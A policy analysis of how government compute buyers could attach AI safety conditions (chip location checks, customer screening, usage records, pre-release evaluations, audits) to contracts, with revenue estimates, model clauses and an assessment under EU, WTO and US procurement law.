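Rental prices suggest that cloud companies have little capacity to spare. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (May 2026), finance chief Colette Kress said that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year, and that the price of renting an A100, an even older chip, had risen nearly 15%. Computing equipment normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, so customers must have been struggling to find newer chips. Kress presented the figures to show that Nvidia's products hold their value, but they would be hard to explain if cloud companies had idle machines.

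Frontier developers are also cloud customers, and they compete with governments for the same capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. The 4 million figure excludes the developers inside Google and Meta. A condition on only these three companies would probably cover less than a quarter of the world's AI compute, although they train some of the most capable models.

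### How much the largest customers spend

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's economic output. They expect companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres. These sums include buildings, power equipment and networking as well as chips. In May, Kress told investors that analysts expected spending by the hyperscalers alone to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

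Nvidia reported $60.1 billion in data centre revenue from hyperscalers in the quarter to October and $47.5 billion from all other customers, including neoclouds, industrial companies and governments, according to secwatch.observer. Revenue from the other customers had nearly tripled in a year, but hyperscalers have pulled ahead again since the spring, when each group brought in about half.

Nvidia reports its sales to governments as "sovereign" revenue. This revenue tripled to more than $30 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, about 14% of the company's total, according to Trefis' article for investors, *Can Sovereign AI Buffer Nvidia Against a Potential Hyperscaler Slowdown?* (2026). In the following quarter, it was more than 80% higher than a year earlier, roughly matching the 85% growth in Nvidia's total revenue.

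Nvidia's "sovereign AI" label overstates how much purchasing ministries control, because it covers national AI projects in which the buyer may be a telephone company or a local cloud provider. It also leaves out some public demand, since a ministry that rents capacity from Microsoft adds to Microsoft's orders.

### Where the compute is

Many publications still use estimates from the first half of 2025, which give the United States 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's client note from February, presents these shares as estimates for 2025–26. But Epoch AI published the figures for the United States and China as of May 2025, and the European figure traces back to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose data run to March of that year. That dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so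 the shares depend on which supercomputers the researchers found.

More recent data are consistent with the older estimate for the United States but not for China. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI computing power sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's chip ownership data. The figures differ partly because the newer one counts what companies own, while the older one counted supercomputers by location. The newer figure also leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia has had no approved way to do much of its business in China, and its current forecasts assume no revenue from data centre chips there.

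*AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compares countries by the electrical capacity of AI data centres. The United States had 9.2 of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, or 67%. Under the plans companies have disclosed, it would have 35.3 of 48.5 gigawatts by 2030, or 73%. China would come next with 2.5 gigawatts and Britain third with 1.4. China's figure is probably too low, since its companies may disclose less about their plans.

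By these estimates, between two thirds and three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A buyer group without the United States would therefore have at most about a third of that compute on its own territory, and its members would mostly import chips or rent capacity from American companies.

### How large a buyer group would be

No government buyer group exists yet, so there are no purchase figures for one, but its size can be estimated from Nvidia's revenue. In its current fiscal year, which ends in January 2027, Nvidia took in $81.6 billion in the first quarter, $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third. It forecasts $130 billion for the fourth, which would bring the total to about $424 billion. If revenue then grows by 75%, as Nvidia expects, it will reach about $741 billion the following year.

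The smallest group is the European tender for compute time. Suppose that all seven planned data centres get built and that each holds 100,000 chips, as many as OpenAI's site in Abilene was running at the end of 2025. At a generous $50,000 per chip, including networking, the chips would cost

7 × 100,000 × $50,000 = $35 billion

or about $12 billion a year if the operators buy them over three years. This counts every chip in the buildings. If public buyers took only a third of the computing time, they would be paying for about $4 billion of chips a year.

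Nvidia's sovereign revenue is the best available proxy for compute spending by the middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with serious AI budgets. If that revenue grows by 80% over the whole year, it will reach about $54 billion. A real buying group would spend less, because some governments would stay out and some of the buyers are private companies. The low estimate below therefore halves the figure.

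The United States government's spending is the hardest to estimate because its agencies get much of their computing through cloud contracts. The table's figure of $5–20 billion a year is a guess, and Nvidia's sovereign figure may already include some of it.

| Buyer group | Purchases per year | Share of Nvidia's revenue this year | Share next year if purchases stay flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU tender, all seven sites | $12 billion | 3% | 2% |
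| Middle powers | $27–54 billion | 6–13% | 4–7% |
| Middle powers and US government | $32–74 billion | 8–17% | 4–10% |

The shares would be about a third lower as a fraction of all AI chips, since Nvidia supplies roughly two thirds of the computing power. The true shares could easily fall outside these ranges, mostly because "sovereign" covers such a mixture of buyers. But even the highest estimate puts governments well behind other customers. Kress said in August that AI labs would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next fiscal year, or roughly $175 billion. The companies governments most want to influence are therefore likely to be worth more to Nvidia than all governments combined. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in such labs, which gives it another reason not to impose conditions on them.

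These shares would be large enough to win some conditions if Nvidia had chips to spare. At a gross margin of about 75%, losing $12 billion of orders a year would reduce its gross profit by $9 billion, far more than an outside audit or regular safety reports would cost. Losing $54 billion would reduce it by about $40 billion. But while other customers are waiting to buy at the same price, Nvidia would lose almost nothing in either case, so the queue weakens a buyer group much more than its modest size does.

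Governments' bargaining power could change quickly. Nvidia's expected revenue and margins for next year imply production costs of around $200 billion, so its $390 billion of supply commitments equal nearly two years' worth. If AI companies cut their spending, Nvidia would still owe its suppliers much of that money and would need customers to take the chips. Governments tend to spend more steadily than companies that depend on investors, so a group of governments that had already agreed on safety conditions could gain a lot of bargaining power in a slump. The group would need its budget and contract terms ready beforehand, and finance ministries are rarely eager to buy in a falling market.

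### Sellers who may need governments more

The same order could matter much more to AMD than to Nvidia. If chips for the seven European sites were each worth 2.3 H100-equivalents, like Google's TPUv7, the sites would need about 540,000 H100-equivalents a year for three years. That is under 5% of Nvidia's annual shipments at its late-2025 pace, but nearly 60% of AMD's. Even if AMD's shipments have doubled since then, the share would still be about 30%. An order that large could persuade AMD to accept a firm-wide condition that no group of governments could get from Nvidia, provided AMD had no other buyers for the chips.

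Newer entrants would depend on public orders even more. Qualcomm, which signed a letter of intent with the European Commission alongside AMD and Nvidia, isn't among the five chip designers that Epoch AI tracks. Almost any government order would be large for its AI chip business and would give it a well-known customer to cite to other buyers.

On the other hand, AMD also has a queue. It needs CoWoS packaging from TSMC, and its newest products use more of it per chip because they combine several pieces of silicon, according to Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027*. It also has very large private customers. In October 2025, it announced that OpenAI would install six gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. At the Abilene site's ratio of about 200 megawatts per 100,000 chips, that is around 3 million chips, more than four times as many as the European sites would hold.

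Even if governments had secured a firm-wide condition at AMD, it would have covered about 5% of the computing power shipped in late 2025. Most frontier developers could avoid such a condition by buying from Nvidia or using Google's chips. A condition on Qualcomm would cover almost nothing at first. Governments have the most influence over the chip designers whose customers matter least for safety. However, if AMD proved that a design feature was workable, such as a built-in way to check a chip's location, Nvidia would find it harder to dismiss that feature as impractical.

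Neoclouds and data centre builders look more promising because they have to borrow, and a government's purchase commitment helps to satisfy their banks. But Nvidia now offers the same service. Under an arrangement that Kress described in August, Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum part of a neocloud's capacity and takes a share of the rental revenue above that level. Gerut reports that Nvidia's guarantees could cost it as much as $108.5 billion. Most of this backs one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, and $3.5 billion backs the leases of AI cloud companies.

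Hyperscalers also compete for neocloud capacity. Meta began renting cloud compute from other companies in late 2025, despite owning more than 2 million H100-equivalents. A neocloud choosing between a government with conditions and a hyperscaler without them will usually prefer the hyperscaler, because it pays just as dependably and its contract is probably shorter. Neoclouds also have the chips to attract such customers. CoreWeave and Nebius, both neoclouds, were among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems.

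Governments have two advantages over Nvidia in guaranteeing data centre debt. First, Nvidia can guarantee only a limited amount. When reports in July suggested that it might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio project, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's own debt against default roughly doubled, from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, according to Birmingham. A large government can back a few billion dollars of data centre debt without noticeably raising its own borrowing costs. Second, Nvidia takes a share of future revenue in return for its guarantee. A government could let the operator keep that revenue and ask for reporting or safety conditions instead, which might cost the operator less.

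This works best for a project that would struggle to find private backers, such as a new operator's site in a country where hyperscalers have shown little interest. At the same $50,000 per chip, the hardware for a single European site with 100,000 chips would cost about $5 billion. That is a little over 1% of Nvidia's yearly revenue, but a public promise to buy a third of the site's computing time could decide whether it gets built. The government's bargaining power would then be over the operator, which controls who uses the machines and can see at least some of what those users do.

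## Which conditions a compute contract can carry and how they are checked

A buyer can bind the data centre's operator, the company that designs the chips, and the developer that rents machines to train and run models. Buyers can already check a good deal about where chips are and who rents them, but much less about models, for which they depend mostly on what the developer or its auditor tells them.

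### Chips

The most developed condition for chips is a location check. Recent Nvidia chips each hold a secret cryptographic key, so a chip can sign a message in a way that proves its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a check would use this. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after t seconds can be no further away than

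d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

The buyer would receive a log of signed replies. Someone holding a smuggled chip could slow its replies, but that would only enlarge the area where the chip could be, so it still could not prove that it is at the approved location. Stealing the chip's key is a more serious attack, because another machine could then answer from that location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key theft as the main security problem. An attacker could also take over a landmark server, which times the replies.

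Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as hard to evade, though this rating is their judgement and not based on tests. They think the US government could introduce it within about a year. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, a tiny fraction of Nvidia's revenue. Researchers have already built a rough version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

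*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more reserved. It concludes that location checks would give inspectors leads and raise smugglers' costs, but have serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected. One weakness is that a chip can answer only when it has power and a network connection, and Transformer reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. The check would then show only that a chip never reported from its destination, and nobody would notice without a register of where each chip belongs. CSET wants a single body to hold that information, even when chips change hands several times.

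Inspectors also have to visit sites that look suspicious, and they can be deceived. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of filling a site with non-working replicas that carried copied serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald write that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors test whether the machines run, and suggest calling in randomly chosen chips at 24 to 48 hours' notice. This would be a small burden on owners because data centres already swap out faulty chips.

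American law may soon make location checks compulsory for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Congress is considering adding it to the annual defence bill. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could require timed replies or only "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal training, objects that inspections at predictable times let a smuggler clear the site first. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a provision that the text does not require a kill switch, a way to disable chips remotely.

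The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his claim. If he is right, a buyer group would be asking for tracking that Nvidia can build but prefers not to promise. Nvidia's reluctance is commercial as well as technical, since foreign customers may distrust chips that send tracking data to anyone.

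A location check would add almost nothing for a ministry that keeps chips in its own building, but it is more useful to one that rents them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that cloud customers can run to rule out false claims about a machine's location without trusting the provider's stated region. To improve public safety, a location condition would have to cover the chips that Nvidia sells to everyone else. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total.

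Other built-in mechanisms are further off. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that they were designed for debugging and that an operator can access them through the firmware. Purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. The paper recommends tamper evidence, such as a sealed enclosure that shows when someone has opened it, because no hardware can be guaranteed secure against a state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that such devices must not leak their owners' trade secrets.

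A buyer group could therefore ask for location checks in its next order, but it could only fund or pre-order tamper-resistant meters for a later generation of chips. A clause that asks for location checks across the whole company might read:

> From 1 January 2028, the Supplier shall activate location verification on every data-centre accelerator it sells to any customer. Each quarter, it shall tell the Purchaser how many accelerators in each country did not respond to a location check.

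### Data-centre operators

A contract could require operators to screen customers, keep usage records, protect the site and report incidents. Operators already collect much of the information a buyer would want, because they need it for billing.

Customer screening, or "know your customer", starts before a customer gets access. The operator records the customer's registration details, owners, directors and intended use, then searches for links to sanctioned or restricted organisations, usually with commercial software. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing the declared use with public business records, so that the operator would question a small biology laboratory asking for an enormous cluster. The buyer receives a signed statement for each large customer or, better, a report from an auditor who has read a sample of the files.

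A determined customer can set up a front company with a believable line of business or split its work among several operators. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate the ownership checks medium and the business comparison low. Screening is still ready to use, because exporters already do a simpler version.

Usage records show what a customer did after it got in. The operator estimates the total number of operations with a formula that Avellar and Grunewald take from earlier work:

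operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, for 30 days (2.59 million seconds). At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the training total of 10^25 above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. At 30%, it performs about 7.8 × 10^24, which is below that threshold. Operators often can't measure utilisation, so the contract should specify what figure to assume. The developer could also rent 5,000 chips from each of two operators, and neither would see a total above the threshold. To detect this, operators would have to share records, as banks do to detect fraud.

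Operators can also guess what a customer is doing from power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, though nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work. Some of the most dangerous uses, such as help with designing a weapon, may need too little compute to be noticed this way.

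For security, a contract could require certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An outside body issues the certificate, which shows that the company manages security in an orderly way but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A buyer worried about the theft of frontier models would also have to require tests in which hired attackers try to break in.

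Incident reporting is the easiest condition to write into a contract and the easiest to evade, because an operator can fail to report incidents or avoid looking closely for them. The contract can make evasion riskier by protecting employees who report problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews will work well, and they need no new technology.

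This model clause for an operator includes a short flow-down:

> The Operator shall verify who owns each customer that uses more than 1,000 accelerators at the Site. It shall tell the Purchaser's auditor within ten working days of any customer's use passing 10^25 operations. It shall calculate that use at 40% utilisation unless it has measured a different figure. The Operator shall write the same duties into its contract with any customer that sublets capacity.

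### Frontier developers

Conditions on developers most directly address the risks that worry governments, but they are the hardest to check. In an evaluation before release, the developer gives outside testers access to a new model and time to look for dangerous abilities, and the buyer receives the testers' report. A developer could evade this by submitting a safer version than the one it sells. In principle, secure areas built into AI chips could prove that the tested and released models are identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects basic versions of this soon, but doubts that current chips would withstand an attack by a state and notes that the science of evaluation is young. A clause that applies only at release would not cover a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

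A US executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for government review of "covered frontier models" before release, according to PPC Land. A purchase contract could require this review.

The best existing basis for outside audits is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four layers of oversight include internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by the board. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form internal monitoring teams by December 31. They also agreed to adopt minimum standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by independent board members by then. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which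 the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

A buyer could use a contract to add what the accord lacks: a deadline for the audit, a copy of the report and a penalty for missing either. The signatories have already agreed to pay for an auditor, so the extra cost would be modest, and by the bargaining argument even a weak buyer may win a cheap condition. The buyer should also specify how deep the audit goes, because a company that picks its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a four-level scale on which the highest level, with short-notice inspections and tests for deliberate deception, is not yet feasible. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud operators, are not among the signatories, so this approach works better for developers than for data centres.

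The safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to assess and reduce severe risks from their most powerful models, use independent evaluators in most cases, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and report serious incidents within fixed deadlines. Most of the large American developers signed, but Meta refused. The code covers models on the European market, but a government elsewhere could require its supplier to follow the chapter and send that government the same reports. A developer that already prepares them for the AI Office would have little extra to do.

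Reports on large training runs are the least reliable item when the developer is the only source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no government independently checks the training totals developers declare. It also lists legal ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or training a new one on the outputs of a larger one. A buyer that sets conditions for both the developer and the data centre operator could compare the developer's report with the operator's usage records. This works when OpenAI trains on rented machines, but not for Google, which trains in its own data centres.

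A clause for developers could cover every release:

> The Developer shall not release any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, to the Purchaser or anyone else, until an evaluator whom the Purchaser has approved has tested the final version for at least 15 working days. The Developer shall send the Purchaser the evaluator's full report.

### Where flow-down clauses stop

Suppose a ministry buys Dell servers with Nvidia chips but is worried about a model OpenAI is training at Abilene. The ministry has no contract with OpenAI, so it would have to impose conditions on the company through flow-down clauses.

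Flow-down clauses work best when they run from the buyer's contractor to the contractor's own suppliers. The US Department of Defense, for example, requires contractors that hold sensitive defence information to report cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass that duty on to subcontractors that handle the information. The ministry could use such a clause to bind Nvidia, or even the memory makers, but only for the parts in its own servers. The clause would not cover Nvidia's sales to the company that hosts OpenAI.

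To bind OpenAI, the ministry would need a clause covering Nvidia's other customers. Nvidia would have to write safety terms into all its sales, and every later seller would have to repeat them. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell to smaller resellers scattered around the world. If one reseller leaves the terms out, they don't bind its customers, and the ministry can complain only to Dell. Export law is stronger because it "follows the goods" and binds foreign resellers who never signed anything. But it doesn't hold Nvidia responsible for a resold chip unless Nvidia knew that the reseller intended to divert it.

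Nvidia could bypass resellers by putting the terms in the licence for the software its chips need, which users must accept wherever they bought the hardware. But O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have linked large numbers of Nvidia's consumer chips to train AI, in breach of the company's terms of service. If Nvidia struggles to enforce terms that protect its profits, it is unlikely to do better with terms that protect the public. It could threaten to cut off updates, but that would add to some foreign customers' existing worries about remote control.

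Working through a data-centre operator is much more direct. An operator that depends on a government's purchase commitment can put safety terms in its contracts with every other tenant and suspend any tenant that breaks them, as cloud companies routinely do. A developer renting there would have to accept evaluations or report its large runs. However, the terms apply only at that site, so a developer that dislikes them can rent elsewhere. An operator would also worry about losing its most valuable tenants, so the government may have to pay more or buy a larger share of the capacity.

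A government that buys AI services contracts directly with the developer, so a chatbot contract is better for setting conditions on models than a much larger order for chips. Chip orders can support conditions on hardware, and spending on data centres can support conditions on who uses them.

### Which conditions protect people outside government

Each of these conditions can be contract-specific or firm-wide, and the choice matters more for some than for others.

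| Condition | Contract-specific version | Firm-wide version | Effect beyond the buyer's own systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Machines the buyer rents | All chips the designer sells | Firm-wide: makes smuggling harder |
| Tamper evidence and meters | The buyer's chips | Every new chip | Firm-wide: large, but years away |
| Customer screening | Tenants at the publicly backed site | Tenants at all the operator's sites | Some even when contract-specific |
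| Usage records | Large users at that site | Large users everywhere | Firm-wide: reveals more large training runs |
| Security standards | Rooms that hold the buyer's data | All sites | Firm-wide: protects other customers' models from theft |
| Incident reports | Incidents that affect the buyer | All serious incidents | Firm-wide: gives warning, but prevents little directly |
| Evaluations before release | The version the buyer uses | All frontier models | Firm-wide: high if a bad result delays release |
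| Outside audits | The government service | The whole company | Firm-wide: high if the auditor has real access |
| Training-run reports | Runs on publicly funded machines | All large runs | Firm-wide: gives early notice |

Customer screening is unusual because it protects outsiders even when the condition is specific to one contract. The operator screens the other customers at the site the government uses, and turning away a dangerous one helps everyone, at least until that customer finds another operator.

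Some conditions reach a supplier's other customers even without a firm-wide clause, because the supplier prefers to make one version of its product. Nvidia would probably not design a separate chip for a few governments, and a developer that has tested a model for one buyer has the results for all its customers. But suppliers can easily limit this. Nvidia, for example, can sell chips with the location check switched off by default. A buyer that wants a condition to protect the public therefore has to ask for that explicitly, within the legal limits on what a public body may demand of a supplier's other business.

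Of the firm-wide conditions, evaluations before release and outside audits probably offer the most safety for the money. They deal with the models themselves, they could start within months, and the largest developers have already accepted versions of them. But a report alone has limited value. The model clause for developers delays a release until the test is over, but would still allow the release of a model that did badly. A stronger clause would require the developer to fix the problems before release, and developers would resist it much more strongly.

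### What the buyer can do about a breach

Withholding money works well for compute time and AI services, which governments pay for monthly. If an operator misses a report, the government can deduct, say, 5% of that month's bill until the report arrives. Chips are harder, because the buyer usually pays on delivery and has little leverage afterwards. The buyer could hold back part of the price for a year. On $5 billion of hardware, holding back 5% would mean $250 million, enough to matter to executives even at Nvidia. But a seller with other buyers waiting may refuse to be paid late.

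Termination is a weaker threat while compute is scarce, because the operator could rent the machines to someone else, possibly for more, while the government would lose capacity that its hospitals or researchers were using. The government should therefore arrange a replacement before it signs. A right to suspend use of a new model while keeping the old one would often be more useful, because the government could exercise it without cutting off its own staff.

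Excluding a supplier from later tenders costs the buyer nothing at first and hurts the supplier in proportion to the business it expects to lose. EU procurement law already lets a public body exclude a company for up to three years if serious failures in an earlier public contract led to termination or damages. Exclusion would be more effective if all members of a buyer group agreed to honour it. They would find it easier to exclude an AI model developer than Nvidia, which they could hardly replace.

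## Whether purchase conditions are lawful and change what suppliers do

Public buyers have the least legal freedom to set the firm-wide conditions that would protect the most people. A private company can refuse a supplier for almost any reason, but a ministry spends public money, so procurement law requires it to treat bidders equally and choose between them on grounds related to what it is buying.

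### The link to the subject matter in European law

The main European law on public buying is *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which each member state has turned into national law. It allows only conditions linked to the "subject-matter" of the contract, meaning what the government is buying. Article 67 defines this link broadly, so a buyer may score anything that relates to the goods or services "at any stage of their life cycle", including how the supplier makes or trades them, even if the finished product looks no different. The buyer must also be able to verify bidders' claims.

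The Court of Justice of the European Union developed this rule in a series of disputes. In the late 1990s Helsinki awarded extra points to companies bidding to run a bus network if their buses had low noise and nitrogen oxide emissions. The city's own transport company won, and a rival, Concordia Bus, complained that almost no other company had buses that could earn the points. In 2002 the Court held that a buyer may reward environmental benefits that save it no money. The criterion must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, appear in the published documents, treat bidders equally and not leave the buyer free to pick whomever it likes. The Court added that a criterion isn't discriminatory just because few companies can meet it. This matters for AI chips because few companies sell them.

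The 2003 case *EVN and Wienstrom* bears more directly on firm-wide conditions. Austria wanted electricity for federal offices that used about 22.5 gigawatt-hours a year, and it gave bidders points for the renewable electricity they could supply beyond that amount. The Court accepted that a buyer may give green electricity a heavy weight, even 45% of the score. But it rejected this criterion because the extra electricity would go to other customers and so had no link to the contract. It also held that a buyer can't use a criterion if it has no way to check bidders' answers. A government that scored AI developers on how they test models it isn't buying would make much the same mistake.

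The Dutch coffee judgment of 2012 concerned a province that wanted its coffee machines stocked with coffee carrying the Max Havelaar fair-trade label. The Court ruled that a buyer may ask for fair-trade coffee, even though fair trade concerns the terms on which the supplier bought the beans and doesn't change the coffee itself. But it faulted the province for demanding a particular label instead of listing the criteria behind it and accepting other proof. It also faulted the province for requiring suppliers to show "socially responsible business" in general, which was too vague and not a proper test of their ability to do the job. The 2014 directive relaxed the rule on labels, but only for labels whose requirements all relate to the purchase. Giosa (2026) objects that a strict reading of this condition can discourage buyers from referring to general certificates at all.

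A recital to the directive rules out conditions about a supplier's "general corporate policy". Buyers can therefore set conditions on how a company makes the product they are buying, but not on how it behaves otherwise. This distinction is fairly clear for a bag of coffee, but an AI model is unusual because the developer trains it once and sells the same model to everyone. If a ministry requires the developer to screen the training data, protect the model from theft and test it for dangerous abilities before release, those requirements all concern how the service it is buying is made, and they also protect every other customer. So European buyers can probably get much of the benefit of a firm-wide condition, as long as they write it about the model they are buying and the developer does not make a separate version for them.

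### What the 2026 reform changes

On September 9, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a single regulation that would apply directly in every member state. Campaigners had hoped the regulation would loosen the link. *Sustainability through public procurement* had recommended removing it, and ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, had asked for a new definition, but the Commission kept the link. According to Swedwatch's *The proposed EU Procurement Act*, the proposal still bars requirements about general corporate policy.

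The reform does make the rule clearer. A draft that circulated before publication and the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* both distinguish direct links, which concern the material substance of the goods, from indirect links, which concern their preparation or production. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*, thinks this settles any remaining doubt about whether buyers are allowed to set conditions on supply chains. But the draft covers production only "to the extent covered by the contract", so a demand about a supplier's other sales would be even harder to defend than it is now.

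Swedwatch, a Swedish group that investigates companies' human rights records, notes that the proposal leaves open whether a supplier's code of conduct is sufficiently linked to the contract. The code shapes how the supplier performs the contract, but it also applies to everything else the company does. Swedish regions have asked suppliers for such policies for years despite this doubt, though Swedwatch expects less confident buyers to hold back for fear of a lawsuit. An AI developer's safety framework, the document explaining how it will handle dangerous abilities, raises the same question. A buyer could reasonably ask to see the framework and how the developer applied it to the model on offer, but requiring the developer to change the framework would be riskier.

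The new security chapter could help buyers more. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, public buyers would have to consider risks such as espionage, cyberattacks and foreign interference from planning a purchase through to performance of the contract, and could exclude bidders or end contracts over them. The earlier draft mentions audits and inspections of suppliers and lets buyers consider a company's past security breaches, wherever they happened. A government could argue that a developer with poor security puts public safety at risk, and the draft counts harm to public safety among the consequences a buyer may weigh. A rejected bidder would reply that the risk has to come from the contract itself. Conditions against the theft of a model the government uses should withstand that objection, but conditions on unrelated research might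 not.

The proposed EU Public Procurement Act will not help soon. The law firm Jones Day does not expect adoption before late 2027 (*Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*), and the rules would not apply until two years after they enter into force (Loyens & Loeff, *From three Directives to one Regulation*). The 2014 directive will therefore govern contracts until at least late 2029.

### The WTO agreement and its security exception

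Governments that buy abroad also have to follow the Agreement on Government Procurement, a treaty among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan have joined, but China has not. The parties promise to treat one another's suppliers as they treat their own, but only for the buyers, goods and services each has listed, and above certain contract values. A European ministry buying chips under the agreement can't reject Nvidia for being American, but it can reject Huawei, because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that companies from countries without such an agreement have no right to equal treatment in European tenders.

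Although the agreement doesn't explicitly include the European link, it limits the tests of a supplier's fitness to those essential for performing the contract and bans technical requirements that create unnecessary obstacles to trade. A safety test that applies equally to American, Japanese and European bidders should be allowed. The agreement also bans "offsets", demands that a supplier invest locally, license its technology or use domestic content in return for the order. This could be a problem for a government that tries to combine safety terms with a new data centre on its own territory.

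The closest precedent for a firm-wide condition comes from Massachusetts. In 1996 the state began adding 10% to bids, when comparing them, from companies that did business in Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. The penalty applied whatever the company was selling to the state. The European Union and Japan complained to the WTO that the law judged suppliers on something unrelated to their ability to fulfil the contract. They suspended the case while American companies challenged the law in US courts, and the WTO panel never ruled. In 2000 the US Supreme Court struck the law down because it conflicted with federal sanctions on Burma.

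A government could instead rely on the agreement's exceptions. One lets a party take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in buying arms or in procurement "indispensable for national security". This wording gives governments wide but probably not unlimited discretion, since a WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review the use of a similar clause in the main treaty on trade in goods. The exception fits a defence ministry's AI contract well, but not a tax office's chatbot. If a group of governments called all its purchases essential to security, it would encourage its trading partners to do the same. Another exception covers measures necessary to protect public safety or human life, but it does not allow arbitrary discrimination.

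### American law and the likely verdict on compute conditions

Federal buyers in the United States have more freedom to set conditions. Eyre writes that contracting officers face very few restrictions on what they can require in a particular contract. Presidents have also set terms for all contractors since 1941, when Franklin Roosevelt banned racial discrimination by defence contractors. Later presidents mostly relied on a 1949 law on federal purchasing, and a 1979 appeals court ruling required their orders to have a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency. In 1996 an appeals court struck down Bill Clinton's order against companies that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labour law. Courts later split over whether the 1949 law allowed Joe Biden to make contractors vaccinate their employees against Covid-19. A president who imposed firm-wide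 AI conditions by order alone would face similar lawsuits, so an act of Congress is the safer basis.

Courts have not ruled on conditions for compute, but the existing cases suggest how European judges would treat them.

| Condition | Likely result under EU rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper evidence in the chips the government buys | Passes | Concerns the goods themselves |
| Security tests at the site that serves the government | Passes | Protects the service |
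| Tests before release of the model the government uses | Passes | Concerns how the developer makes the service |
| Screening of other tenants at the same site | Probably passes | A hostile tenant could threaten the government's own work |
| Audit of the whole company | Doubtful | Passes only for the parts that affect the service |
| Location checks on chips sold to others | Probably fails | Same defect as the Austrian electricity criterion |
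| Reports on all large training runs | Probably fails | Most runs have nothing to do with the contract |

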